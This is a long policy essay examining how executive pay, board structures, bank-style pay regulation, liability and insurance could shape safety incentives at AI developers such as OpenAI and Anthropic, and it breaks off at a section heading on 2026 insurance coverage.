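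This matters for pay because staff are paid largely in shares. If the trustees pushed for a plan that made everyone wait five extra years, thousands of voters would personally lose out. A plan that applied only to the few people who decide on releases would cost most employees nothing, so they would have much less reason to side with the founders against it.

### OpenAI's promises to two states

OpenAI's Foundation has stronger legal powers than Anthropic's trust, mainly because two attorneys general insisted on them. In late 2024 OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business. Page Hedley, a former employee, helped organise open letters that urged the attorneys general to block the plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She opened a review and hired an investment bank to study the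 deal. OpenAI changed its plan after she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed it to, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The department is describing its own success, but OpenAI did drop the original proposal, and the nonprofit kept control.

In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to the revised plan in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum with OpenAI is the more detailed. The Foundation holds special shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and also let it remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up those shares. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself, change its public purpose or create other shares that vote for directors. On safety and security, directors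 may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can demand changes to a model or stop its release even if the company's own risk limits would allow it. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate first decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee can then step in.

The committee's veto can prevent a dangerous release without removing the executive's reason to attempt one. In the release example, the firm is worth 110 if it takes care and an expected 135 if it rushes. Suppose the committee would catch half of all rushed releases and send the firm back to do the careful testing. Trying to rush would then be worth 122.5 on average, so a shareholder would still try. She would stop only if a halt left her worse off than taking care from the start. If a halted release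 left the firm worth 100, for instance, she would prefer to take care if the chance of a halt were above about 71%.

### Who decides pay at OpenAI?

One of the undertakings concerns who decides pay. OpenAI must have a compensation committee made up entirely of independent directors, meaning people who are not employees and who, in the board's opinion, have no interest that could compromise their judgement. The published terms do not cover the amount, form or conditions of executive pay.

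The Foundation chooses the company's directors, who choose the compensation committee, which sets pay. Shareholders cannot take away the Foundation's power to choose directors, so if it wanted executives to lose shares after a serious accident, it could replace directors until the board agreed. But Fried and Reiter found in May 2026 that all but one of the Foundation's directors were also directors of the company. Sam Altman belonged to both boards when OpenAI reorganised. If the Foundation corrected the company's pay plan, its directors would largely be overruling themselves.

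The attorneys general saw this problem and required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who don't serve on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, already qualified. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI and was one of Anthropic's first trustees. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, which should include the compensation committee, and he receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive. He is therefore well placed to notice a pay plan that rewards haste, but he can't vote on it.

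Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman in 2023 counts against this view, even if the directors acted for reasons other than safety. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, considered the final settlement better than the earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation has a similar conflict, because its 26% stake, worth $130 billion at the October 2025 price, will fund its charitable work.

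The Foundation could add a rule to the corporate governance guidelines that part of every senior executive's award must depend on safety. The company needs the Foundation's approval to amend the guidelines, so the rule would stay until the Foundation agreed to remove it. The best time to add it would be before Altman receives his first shares, because the board could then set his terms without having to renegotiate an existing award.

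The attorneys general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks its undertakings, but none of these covers executives' incentives. They can still ask questions, and senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter. OpenAI must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and the report could cover how it pays executives. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that the attorneys general expressly relied on OpenAI meeting their conditions when they agreed not to object.

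The attorneys general of California and Delaware probably had the most bargaining power before they agreed to OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI must now give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new purpose or the loss of its rights to appoint directors. A stock-market listing that left those rights alone might not require notice. Both attorneys general are also elected, so a successor may care more or less about executive incentives.

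### The federal tax on nonprofit pay

US tax law discourages charities from paying people too much, but this may not settle the question of pay at OpenAI. Under section 4960 of the tax code, a charity owes a 21% tax on any employee's pay above $1 million a year, so paying an executive $11 million would cost it an extra $2.1 million. The tax used to apply mainly to a charity's five best-paid employees, but Congress extended it to all employees from 2026.

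Pay from a related company counts towards the tax's $1 million threshold. Under the regulations, a company is related if the charity holds more than half of its shares, measured by votes or by value. The Foundation owns only 26% of OpenAI by value, but it alone elects the directors, so lawyers could argue that it holds more than half of the votes. Even if OpenAI is related, the tax covers only the pay of people the charity employs. Someone who works only for the company is not the Foundation's employee, even if she sits on the Foundation's board. The tax might apply to the pay of an executive who was also an officer of the Foundation.

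Another rule, section 4958, taxes an insider who receives more from a charity than her work is reasonably worth. She owes 25% of the excess, and 200% if she doesn't return it. The rule can cover pay that comes through a company the charity controls. But what counts as reasonable depends partly on what similar businesses pay for similar work. Anthropic's awards to the Amodeis have set a very high benchmark, so Altman could receive an enormous award without owing the tax.

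Neither tax depends on what the pay rewards. Section 4960 would not tax a $900,000 bonus for releasing a model ahead of a rival, but it would tax a $5 million award that an executive would lose if an accident happened. Neither tax applies to Anthropic because the company and its trust are not charities.

State officials have also sued over nonprofit pay, and the best-known case shows how a commercial structure can block such suits. In 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued Richard Grasso, the former head of the New York Stock Exchange, over a payout of about $140 million. The exchange was a nonprofit when it paid him, but by 2008 it was part of a listed company, and an appeals court ruled that the attorney general no longer had the authority to pursue the case. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are in a stronger position because OpenAI's Foundation is still a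 charity, but the shares would come from the company, not the Foundation.

### Do these bodies give in to money?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the Harvard Law Review chapter, doubts that any arrangement of this kind can last. An AI developer needs vast amounts of capital and a small number of highly skilled people, so it offers shares to both investors and employees. The chapter calls employees with shares "superstakeholders" because the company depends on their work and they also gain from its profits. Investors can refuse to provide more money and employees can leave, so directors who put the mission first can't resist them for long. The chapter concludes that a drift towards profit may be "inevitable".

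Later events fit this prediction fairly well. OpenAI tried to free its business from the nonprofit a year later, and Anthropic weakened its trust shortly before selling shares to the public. But the attorneys general stopped OpenAI's move, which suggests that drift is not inevitable when an outside official has the legal power to object. At Anthropic, the extra power went to the founders rather than investors. The founders may use it to protect the mission, though Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors told DT Next that they are "accountable to themselves".

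Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite failure. They argue that trustees and foundation directors, whom they call "guardians", may do too much as well as too little because they answer to nobody. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies set up a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits, and lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 it gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

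Fried and Reiter see the 2023 crisis at OpenAI as a similar case, in which the board nearly wiped out the investors and also damaged its own cause. Several researchers known for their concern about safety later left to start rival companies, and Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result. Two cases are not many, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. Both cases also partly support the drift argument. Unilever overrode one board, and investors and staff defeated the other, so one could equally conclude that the guardians acted but commercial interests prevailed.

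Changing a pay plan would be far less dramatic than dismissing a chief executive or starting a boycott. Staff are unlikely to threaten to resign because their boss has to wait longer for her shares, and the board would not have to replace her at short notice. The new plan could affect many later decisions without a fight over each one. The company might still lose executives to competitors, and Fried and Reiter point out that one company's restraint achieves little if rivals take the opportunities it gives up.

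### Trustees chosen by the company

Anthropic selected the original members of the trust that oversees it. Those trustees choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Shah, the current chair, has served since June 2023, so the company chose him. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Shah, who runs a global health organisation.

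Somebody had to choose the first trustees, and an investor would hardly have been more neutral than Anthropic's founders. The trustees appoint their own successors, and Morley and colleagues compare this to a nonprofit hospital, whose directors do the same. The trustees receive fixed pay and cannot own shares, which removes one obvious reason to please the company. The founders didn't have to create a trust, so they may well have wanted trustees who would sometimes disagree with them. Still, people tend to choose others who share their outlook, and trustees whom the founders admired might accept executive pay based on the share price as normal without being pressured.

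Like Anthropic's trustees, OpenAI's Foundation directors choose their own successors, but an attorney general can take the directors to court on the public's behalf. Only Anthropic itself and groups of shareholders with large, long-standing holdings can enforce the terms of Anthropic's trust. Members of the public who think the trustees are neglecting executives' incentives can write to them but can't make them answer.

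## Could governments regulate pay at AI developers?

The attorneys general could set conditions for OpenAI because its parent is a charity. Lawmakers could pass a pay law that covered every developer, whether or not it has a charitable parent or is publicly listed, and whoever holds the votes. They have passed pay laws for banks, whose failure hurts depositors and taxpayers as well as shareholders. But no major AI law sets terms for executives' pay, and neither do the leading bills in the US Congress, judging by their summaries and press coverage.

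### Bankers' pay in Britain

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, regulates the pay of "material risk takers", staff whose work can expose a bank to serious risk. Its rulebook lists some of these roles. The PRA's guidance on the rules, *Remuneration* (2025), tells banks to add anyone else who fits the description and to consider whether the best-paid 0.3% of their staff do.

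Banks must hold back at least 40% of the first £660,000 of a risk taker's bonus, and 60% of anything above that, for at least four years. On a £1 million bonus, they must hold back at least £468,000. At least half of the bonus must consist of shares or similar instruments. "Bonus" here includes share awards and long-term incentive plans, so a bank can't avoid the rule by paying in stock. Staff who earn no more than £660,000 are exempt from deferral if no more than a third of their pay is variable.

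If something goes wrong, the bank can cancel pay it has awarded but not yet delivered (malus) or take back pay it has already delivered (clawback). Clawback must remain possible for at least seven years, and up to ten for senior managers.

The triggers are much wider than in Anthropic's clawback policy, which applies only after an accounting correction. A British bank should consider cutting pay after misconduct, a serious error, a sharp fall in performance or a serious failure of risk management, even if the failure cost the bank nothing. The cuts should extend to people who ought to have noticed the problem and senior staff who set the bank's culture. In deciding how much to cut, the bank must consider harm to customers and taxpayers as well as its own losses. While it investigates someone, it should freeze that person's unvested awards.

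Each bank writes its own pay policy, and the PRA doesn't decide individual bonuses. The largest banks give the PRA a list of their risk takers every year. The PRA can take enforcement action if a bank breaks the rules.

The rules apply whether or not a firm is listed on a stock market. They cover building societies, which belong to their members, and the British branches of foreign banks. A firm without ordinary shares can use equivalent ownership interests instead. A similar rule for AI could cover OpenAI today.

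### Britain's looser rules and the EU's bonus cap

Britain relaxed its rules on bankers' pay in October 2025. Senior managers previously waited up to seven years for deferred pay, then had to keep any shares for another 6 to 12 months, according to the PRA. Banks must now defer £468,000 of a senior manager's £1 million bonus, down from £600,000. The regulators wanted to make British banks more competitive and bring the rules closer to those of other countries.

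The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), which sets out the changes, explains why the regulators chose four years. In recent years, 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking came to light within four years of the decision, but less than half did within three. One respondent had asked for a three-year minimum. The PRA relies on clawback and frozen awards to deal with problems that surface later.

Two other changes made the rules stricter. Banks must now consider cutting the pay of more senior managers when something goes wrong, and a senior manager's bonus must reflect how well they dealt with the supervisor's concerns.

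The EU also limits bonuses at banks. *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) caps a risk taker's variable pay at the level of their fixed pay, or at twice that level if the bank's owners agree by a large majority. Britain inherited this cap and later removed it (Shamsee, Loxley and colleagues, 2025).

| | Britain | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bonus deferred | 40% up to £660,000, 60% above | At least 40%, or 60% for very large bonuses |
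| Minimum deferral | Four years | Four years, or five for senior managers of significant banks |
| Paid in shares or similar | At least half | At least half |
| Cap on bonus | None | 100% of fixed pay, or 200% with owners' approval |

Two of the directive's lesser-known terms would matter at an AI developer. Staff may not personally hedge or insure against losing their bonuses, and those who would gain from a higher bonus cap may not vote their own shares on it. A similar voting ban at Anthropic would exclude the founders' 50.1% of the vote from any ballot on their own pay.

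### The American rule that never arrived

Congress required something similar in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis. Section 956 tells six agencies to ban incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial institutions, either because the pay is excessive or because it could lead to a large loss, according to the SEC's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2016). The section covers institutions with at least $1 billion in assets, including credit unions, which have no outside shareholders.

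The agencies proposed a rule in April 2011 and received more than 10,000 comments (Davis Polk 2024). They proposed a different version in 2016, which would have made the largest institutions defer 60% of their senior executives' bonuses for four years and limited how much stock options could count towards that 60%. The agencies then took no further action for eight years.

In May 2024 some of the agencies revived the 2016 text. According to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, all six had to adopt the proposal before they could publish it for official comment. The SEC and the Federal Reserve never adopted it. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, told Congress that he wanted to understand what problem the rule would solve. In March 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew its staff's permission to publish the proposal, after Reed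 (2025) proposed this to its board in *Withdrawal of Proposed Rules*. That September the SEC moved the rule to its long-term agenda, according to *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025), a post on a blog for pay advisers. The agencies have not issued a final rule.

Congress left the important numbers to regulators and gave each of six agencies the power to stall. Sixteen years of failure suggest that a pay law for AI would be harder to block if it named one agency and set the percentages itself.

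### The clawback rule for listed companies

Dodd-Frank also contained pay rules for listed companies in every industry. *Revisiting Financial Institution Incentive Compensation Rules Under Dodd-Frank*, a podcast by the law firm Troutman, mentions shareholder votes on pay ("say-on-pay"), disclosure of how pay relates to performance, and mandatory clawback. The clawback rule did not take effect until 2023. If a listed company must correct its accounts, it has to recover any bonus pay from the previous three years that its executives would not have earned under the corrected figures, even if none of them was at fault.

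If an executive received $10 million for hitting a revenue target, and the corrected accounts show that she should have received $6 million, the rule requires the company to recover the extra $4 million. It doesn't require the company to recover any pay if one of its models kills people but its accounts were accurate. The rule also doesn't apply to OpenAI, which isn't publicly listed.

### What AI laws do about pay

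California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law on the most capable AI models. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. It contains nothing about executives' pay. A developer that breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is less than Dario Amodei's salary, and the company pays the fine. The act does protect safety staff from retaliation if they report a serious danger, and retaliation should include taking away their shares.

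New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and doesn't address pay either. But it places the new supervisor inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already oversees banks and insurers.

The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines could be large enough to affect a share price, but the act doesn't regulate executives' pay. Its code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily to help show that they comply, comes closer, because its examples of a healthy risk culture include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking by staff who handle the most serious risks. The code sets no percentages and doesn't mention deferral or clawback, so a developer could satisfy this part without changing its chief executive's pay. The EU could make this part more specific when it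 revises the code, but Meta refused to sign the current version, and a stricter one might lose signatories.

### Bills and proposals in Washington

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI signed an accord with the president that mostly covers measures such as safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Congress has several stronger proposals to consider.

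| Proposal | Main effect on companies | Reported terms on pay or individuals |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits, and government power to act against a dangerous model | None on pay |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | A duty of care, and government power to block a model | None on pay |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Safety tests, outside evaluation, and a court order to stop a model | Evaluators' pay may not depend on their findings |
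| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A pause, federal charters and forced surrender of technology | Up to 20 years in prison |

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call described their first draft in June in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only weaker state laws and require audits when a developer uses AI to help build new models.

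Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September draft in the Senate would also override state AI laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, a leading Democrat, has published her own principles, which give the federal government a role in testing models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

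Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. It would have outside evaluators review each large developer and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators directly, but the pay could not depend on the results, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. This condition guards against pay biasing safety judgements, but it applies only to the evaluators, so the executive who decides whether to release a model could still be paid mostly in shares.

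In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei called for evaluators inside developers, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of these measures concerns pay, though a compulsory wait would reduce what an executive could gain by hurrying.

#### Prison terms and a public stake

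The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would apply most directly to individuals. It would ban AI that exceeds human abilities across most tasks and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department writes safety rules. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that developers would need a federal charter and would have to give regulators full access to their staff and systems.

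A prison sentence would matter even to a founder with $20 billion, who might not notice a cancelled bonus. But the penalties Sanders and Casar describe in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* apply to people who try to break or get around the bans and pauses. An executive who carelessly released a permitted model would probably not face them. The charter might affect everyday decisions more, because the new department could make a pay plan one of the charter's conditions, though their summary doesn't propose this.

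A separate U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would change who votes on pay. Large AI companies would have to issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of each share class. A founder with 60% of the votes would end up with 30%, and the fund could defeat any pay plan put to a shareholder vote on its own. The fund's representatives on each board could put public safety ahead of profit without breaching their duties. Whenever an executive's shares vested, the company would also have to issue an equal number to the fund, so paying in stock would dilute other shareholders twice as much.

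Halving every owner's stake would not in itself make anyone more careful, since it would halve possible gains and losses alike. Any added caution would have to come from the fund's votes, but the fund would also have a financial incentive to favor higher AI share prices. It could pay out up to 5% of its value each year for the public's benefit, so the public would gain when AI shares rose, much as OpenAI's Foundation does now.

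Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. President Trump has resisted rules that might slow the industry. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster. Anthropic's draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, but it doesn't list pay, so a state law on pay might survive.

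### Regulating companies rather than models

Many AI rules apply to a model once its training has used more than a certain amount of computing power. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should instead cover the large companies that build the most advanced systems. For example, they suggest the law could cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI.

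Their main objection to computing thresholds is that they miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding. It would almost certainly have fallen outside a California bill vetoed that year, which covered models above a set amount of computing used in training. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold would also cover models well behind the most advanced ones. A company's spending changes more slowly and is easier for a legislator to follow.

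Some risks come from how a developer is run rather than from any single model. A developer might guard its secrets badly, fail to vet its staff or quietly abolish a safety committee. US law often regulates financial firms themselves, not just their products, for similar reasons, since a lapse in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous.

A developer could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its research among several companies. The authors reply that banking regulators already trace who controls such structures, and that so few firms work at this level that evasion would be obvious. They find it harder to answer the objection that, if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a rule for big spenders will miss many of the people who could do harm.

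Pay fits this approach well because it is a feature of the company rather than of any model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples of possible duties include independent audits of risky decisions and a chief risk officer who reports to the board. Pay isn't among the examples, but Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the content of the rules open.

### A minimal pay rule for AI developers

Most of the parts for a basic rule already exist in banking law or in proposals for AI.

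| Part | Minimal rule | Model for it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Any group spending over $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI, listed or not | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
| Staff | Anyone who can approve, delay or block a release or cut its testing, after a check of the top 0.3% of earners | British bank rules |
| Deferral | 60% of bonuses and share awards for four years | British bank rules |
| Trigger | Breaking safety commitments or misleading a supervisor, even if nobody is hurt | British bank rules and SB 53 |
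| New employers | May replace cancelled pay only on the same terms | EU directive |
| Supervisor | One agency, with the percentages written into the law | The failure of section 956 |

The definition of staff would cover people whom US pay disclosure rules don't cover, such as Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind. British bank rules likewise cover people elsewhere in a corporate group if they pose a risk to the bank.

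Deferring pay for four years would change little by itself, because technology companies already spread share awards over three or four years. Executives at Anthropic lose unvested shares mainly by leaving. Under the bank model, they would also lose them after a serious safety failure, and the company could still cancel deferred pay after they had left.

#### What should trigger a loss of pay?

A rule that cancelled pay only after a disaster would be too weak. In the version of the release example where the firm survives a disaster, it is worth 150 if the manager rushes and 110 if she takes care. If the firm cancels 60% of her shares after a disaster, she still does better by rushing unless the chance of disaster is above 44%. If it cancels all of them, that threshold falls to 27%. The public would want her to take care whenever the chance is above 4%. No pay rule can lower her threshold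 that far by punishing disasters, because she can't lose more than she has.

A rule could instead cancel pay for skipping the tests. If the supervisor caught the executive more than 44% of the time and the firm then cancelled 60% of her shares, she would do better by taking care, however unlikely a disaster was. But she would also take care when rushing was worth the risk. With a 2% chance of disaster, for example, the rushed release would be worth 130 to society and the careful one 110. The rule would therefore be only as good as the tests it enforced, and choosing safety measures is also hard.

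The trigger also shouldn't punish people for finding a danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties in a model brought a developer under regulation, developers would have a reason not to look for them. An executive who lost money whenever her staff reported a problem would have the same reason. It would be better to cancel the pay of executives who hide or ignore a problem, and let those who report it promptly keep theirs.

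#### Who would supervise it?

Anthropic's draft bill would have the Commerce Department receive evaluators' reports, and the department could check pay policies at the same time. But the department also exists to promote American business, so it might be a reluctant supervisor. New York's Department of Financial Services has less reach but more relevant experience, having issued guidance in 2016 on staff bonuses at the banks it regulates. The SEC knows most about executive pay, but its disclosure rules mainly cover listed companies, and it did not join the 2024 attempt to revive section 956.

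#### The limits for founders

Even a well-designed rule on pay would have little effect on founders, because most of their wealth is in shares they already own. If Anthropic cancelled 60% of Dario Amodei's 2026 award, he would lose about $200 million at the listing price. That is about 1% of the value of his existing holding, so a release that lifted the share price by slightly more than 1% would make up for it. For Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, a similar loss would be about 12% of the value of his older options. The rule would matter most to hired executives, the managers below them and the founders' eventual successors.

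Governments could go further and limit how quickly risk takers can sell any shares they own, which would also cover founders. This would interfere with property rights much more than placing conditions on new awards.

### Can a supervisor judge AI risk?

Bank supervisors can look at loan losses and capital, but AI supervisors have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and their behaviour is harder to explain.

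Part of the British system works without such a measure. The PRA writes to a bank about problems it wants fixed, the bank records which senior manager is responsible for each urgent task, and the manager's bonus reflects whether the task gets done. A supervisor of AI developers could do the same with specific tasks, such as fixing a security flaw or finishing a test before release. Checking whether a task was done is much easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

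This could become box-ticking, and two respondents warned the PRA about a "tick-list" mentality. Tying pay to the developers' published safety frameworks would have a similar weakness, because executives who lost pay for breaking their company's promises would have a reason to make the promises vague. The supervisor or an outside evaluator would need the power to reject a framework that promised too little.

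No one knows how long AI failures take to surface. A fault in a model may show up within weeks, whereas a theft of the company's secrets could stay hidden for years. The PRA chose four years by looking at how long past failures had taken to surface. The incident reports that California now requires could eventually provide similar evidence for AI, so it would make sense to start with four years and let the supervisor lengthen the period.

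### Would talented people leave?

The evidence from banking is mildly reassuring about the effect of pay rules on recruitment and retention. In a study for the European Commission, the institute for financial services (2016) could not verify that the EU's rules had made it harder for banks to attract and keep staff from unregulated sectors. The study was early, though, and it also found problems with clawback clauses. Respondents to the consultation on Britain's looser rules, however, said the changes as a whole would help firms compete for talent.

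AI developers compete for a much smaller group of people, and they pay far more. If a rule covered every large American developer, an employee couldn't escape it by moving from OpenAI to Google, but she could still join a small start-up or a foreign company. A start-up's shares are risky, but that may not deter someone who left to avoid having her pay cancelled.

Without the rule on new employers, a rival could hire an executive who was about to lose her shares and compensate her in full, so the rival would bear the loss instead of the executive. The EU directive requires any such payment to have its own deferral and clawback terms.

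Most AI researchers don't decide when a model is ready for release, so a narrow definition of risk takers would leave them out. That would answer much of the objection, but a few senior researchers do make that decision, and they are the people rivals most want to hire.

### Would companies raise salaries instead?

This objection is strongest against a cap. Dario Amodei's salary is $1.38 million, and his 2026 share award was worth about $335 million at the listing price. If the EU's limit applied, he could receive at most $2.76 million in variable pay, and Anthropic would have to raise his salary to about $112 million to give him the same total. A company that needs its cash for computing would strongly resist that, and if it didn't raise salaries, its executives would have to accept much less or go somewhere the cap didn't apply. If it did pay the higher salary, he would receive the money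 even if a release went badly, and there would be less deferred pay to cancel.

Deferral creates less of this pressure because it doesn't change the size of the award. The regulators made a related argument for loosening the British rules. They expect shorter deferral to encourage banks to shift pay from salaries to bonuses, where the remaining rules apply.

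## Can liability and insurance change executives' incentives?

A pay rule needs a supervisor who can decide in advance which precautions matter. Under liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, the company makes that decision. If shareholders lose money whenever a model does damage, executives who own shares have a reason to work out how much care is worthwhile, even if their pay plans don't change.

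### How damages reach an executive

Damages come out of a company's assets, so they lower the value of its shares. If a court ordered Anthropic to pay $20 billion, about 1.2% of what the company was worth when it listed, Dario Amodei's shares would lose roughly $230 million in value. Cancelling 60% of his 2026 award would cost him slightly less than that.

This only works while the company can pay. The invented firm from earlier would be worth 110 after a careful release or 150 after a rushed one. Assume it survives a disaster and a court makes it pay for the harm until its money runs out. The table shows how low the chance of disaster must be for each party to do better if the firm rushes.

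| Harm to other people | Owner of all the shares | Holder of an option (strike price 100) | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 150 | 27% | 80% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 80% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 80% | 0.4% |

The shareholder's interests match the public's until the harm reaches 150, the most she can lose. The option holder has nothing more to lose once the harm reaches 50, because her option is then worthless. The same lawsuit therefore deters executives less if the company pays them mostly in options.

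Victims also have to persuade a court that the company failed to take reasonable care, which may mean more care than its industry normally takes. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tugboat owner that a US court found negligent in 1932 because its tug had no working radio receiver, although few tugs carried one. A court might likewise find an AI developer negligent for testing too little, even if its rivals tested no more.

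### How much could developers pay?

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay what it owes its victims. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout wrote that a $20 billion bill could well bankrupt Anthropic. By October 2026 Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. Meta remains in business after agreeing in August to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, according to The Straits Times.

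Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, gives two larger losses for comparison. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic's money would just cover the damage from Katrina if the company ignored the roughly $800 billion it has committed to spend on computing. The pandemic's cost is about nine times the company's value at its listing.

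Trout doubts that the ability to pay is the main problem, though, and suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Trout sees bigger problems in the race between developers, overconfident founders, and managers who expect to have moved on before a rare accident happens. Damages that arrive years later do little about any of these problems.

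### Making developers buy insurance

Insurance can easily make companies less careful, since the insurer pays for accidents. It makes a company more careful only if the insurer can see how much care the company takes and sets the premium accordingly.

Suppose the law made the invented firm insure against the full 1,000 of harm. If a rushed release had a 10% chance of disaster, a fair premium would be 100. The firm would be worth 50 after paying it, compared with 110 for the careful release, so the owner would choose the careful release. She would rush only if the chance of disaster were below 4%, which is also the public's limit. Because the firm pays the premium whether or not anything goes wrong, the option holder's limit would also fall from 80% to 4%, and the premium would affect even an executive who planned to leave in two years.

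A developer has no financial reason to insure against damages that it could never pay, so the law would have to require it to. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes a narrow requirement that would cover catastrophes but not everyday errors, because developers already lose customers over those. Developers could not meet the requirement by using a subsidiary as their insurer. Ideally, they would all join one specialist mutual, an insurer owned by its customers.

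The proposal would affect pay only indirectly, through the share price. The tools Trout lists for insurers include inspections, safety codes and refusing claims after gross negligence, but not conditions on bonuses. An insurer could add such a condition, for example by charging less to developers that cancel the shares of executives who skip tests. Unlike most investors, an insurer has no reason to favour a rushed release, because it collects a premium, pays for disasters and gains nothing when the share price soars.

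### Where insurance has made industries safer

Car insurers in the United States jointly pay for an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash. The economist Judson Boomhower found that oil and gas drillers in Texas did less environmental damage after the state made them carry insurance.

Nuclear power is the closest parallel to AI, and its record is mixed. Commercial insurers already covered American reactors when one at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The operators then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They also set up a mutual insurer that covers only the institute's members and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. The institute once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers the arrangement unusually effective, but notes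 that it depends on a regulator that can revoke licences.

Some insurers have also failed, by underpricing risks to win customers, accepting box-ticking or encouraging clients to hide information. The US government's terrorism insurance programme charges insurers roughly flat rates, and there is evidence that the programme has made them less careful. Trout finds that insurers can generally price a danger they know about, even if they are unsure how likely it is, but struggle with dangers that nobody has thought of; AI may pose many of these.

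Lawmakers who require insurance may also limit what the company owes. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps a nuclear operator's liability, and Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap doesn't limit the harm. If the law capped the invented firm's liability at 500, all of it insured, the owner would rush whenever the chance of disaster was below 8%, twice the public's limit.

### What insurers will cover in 2026

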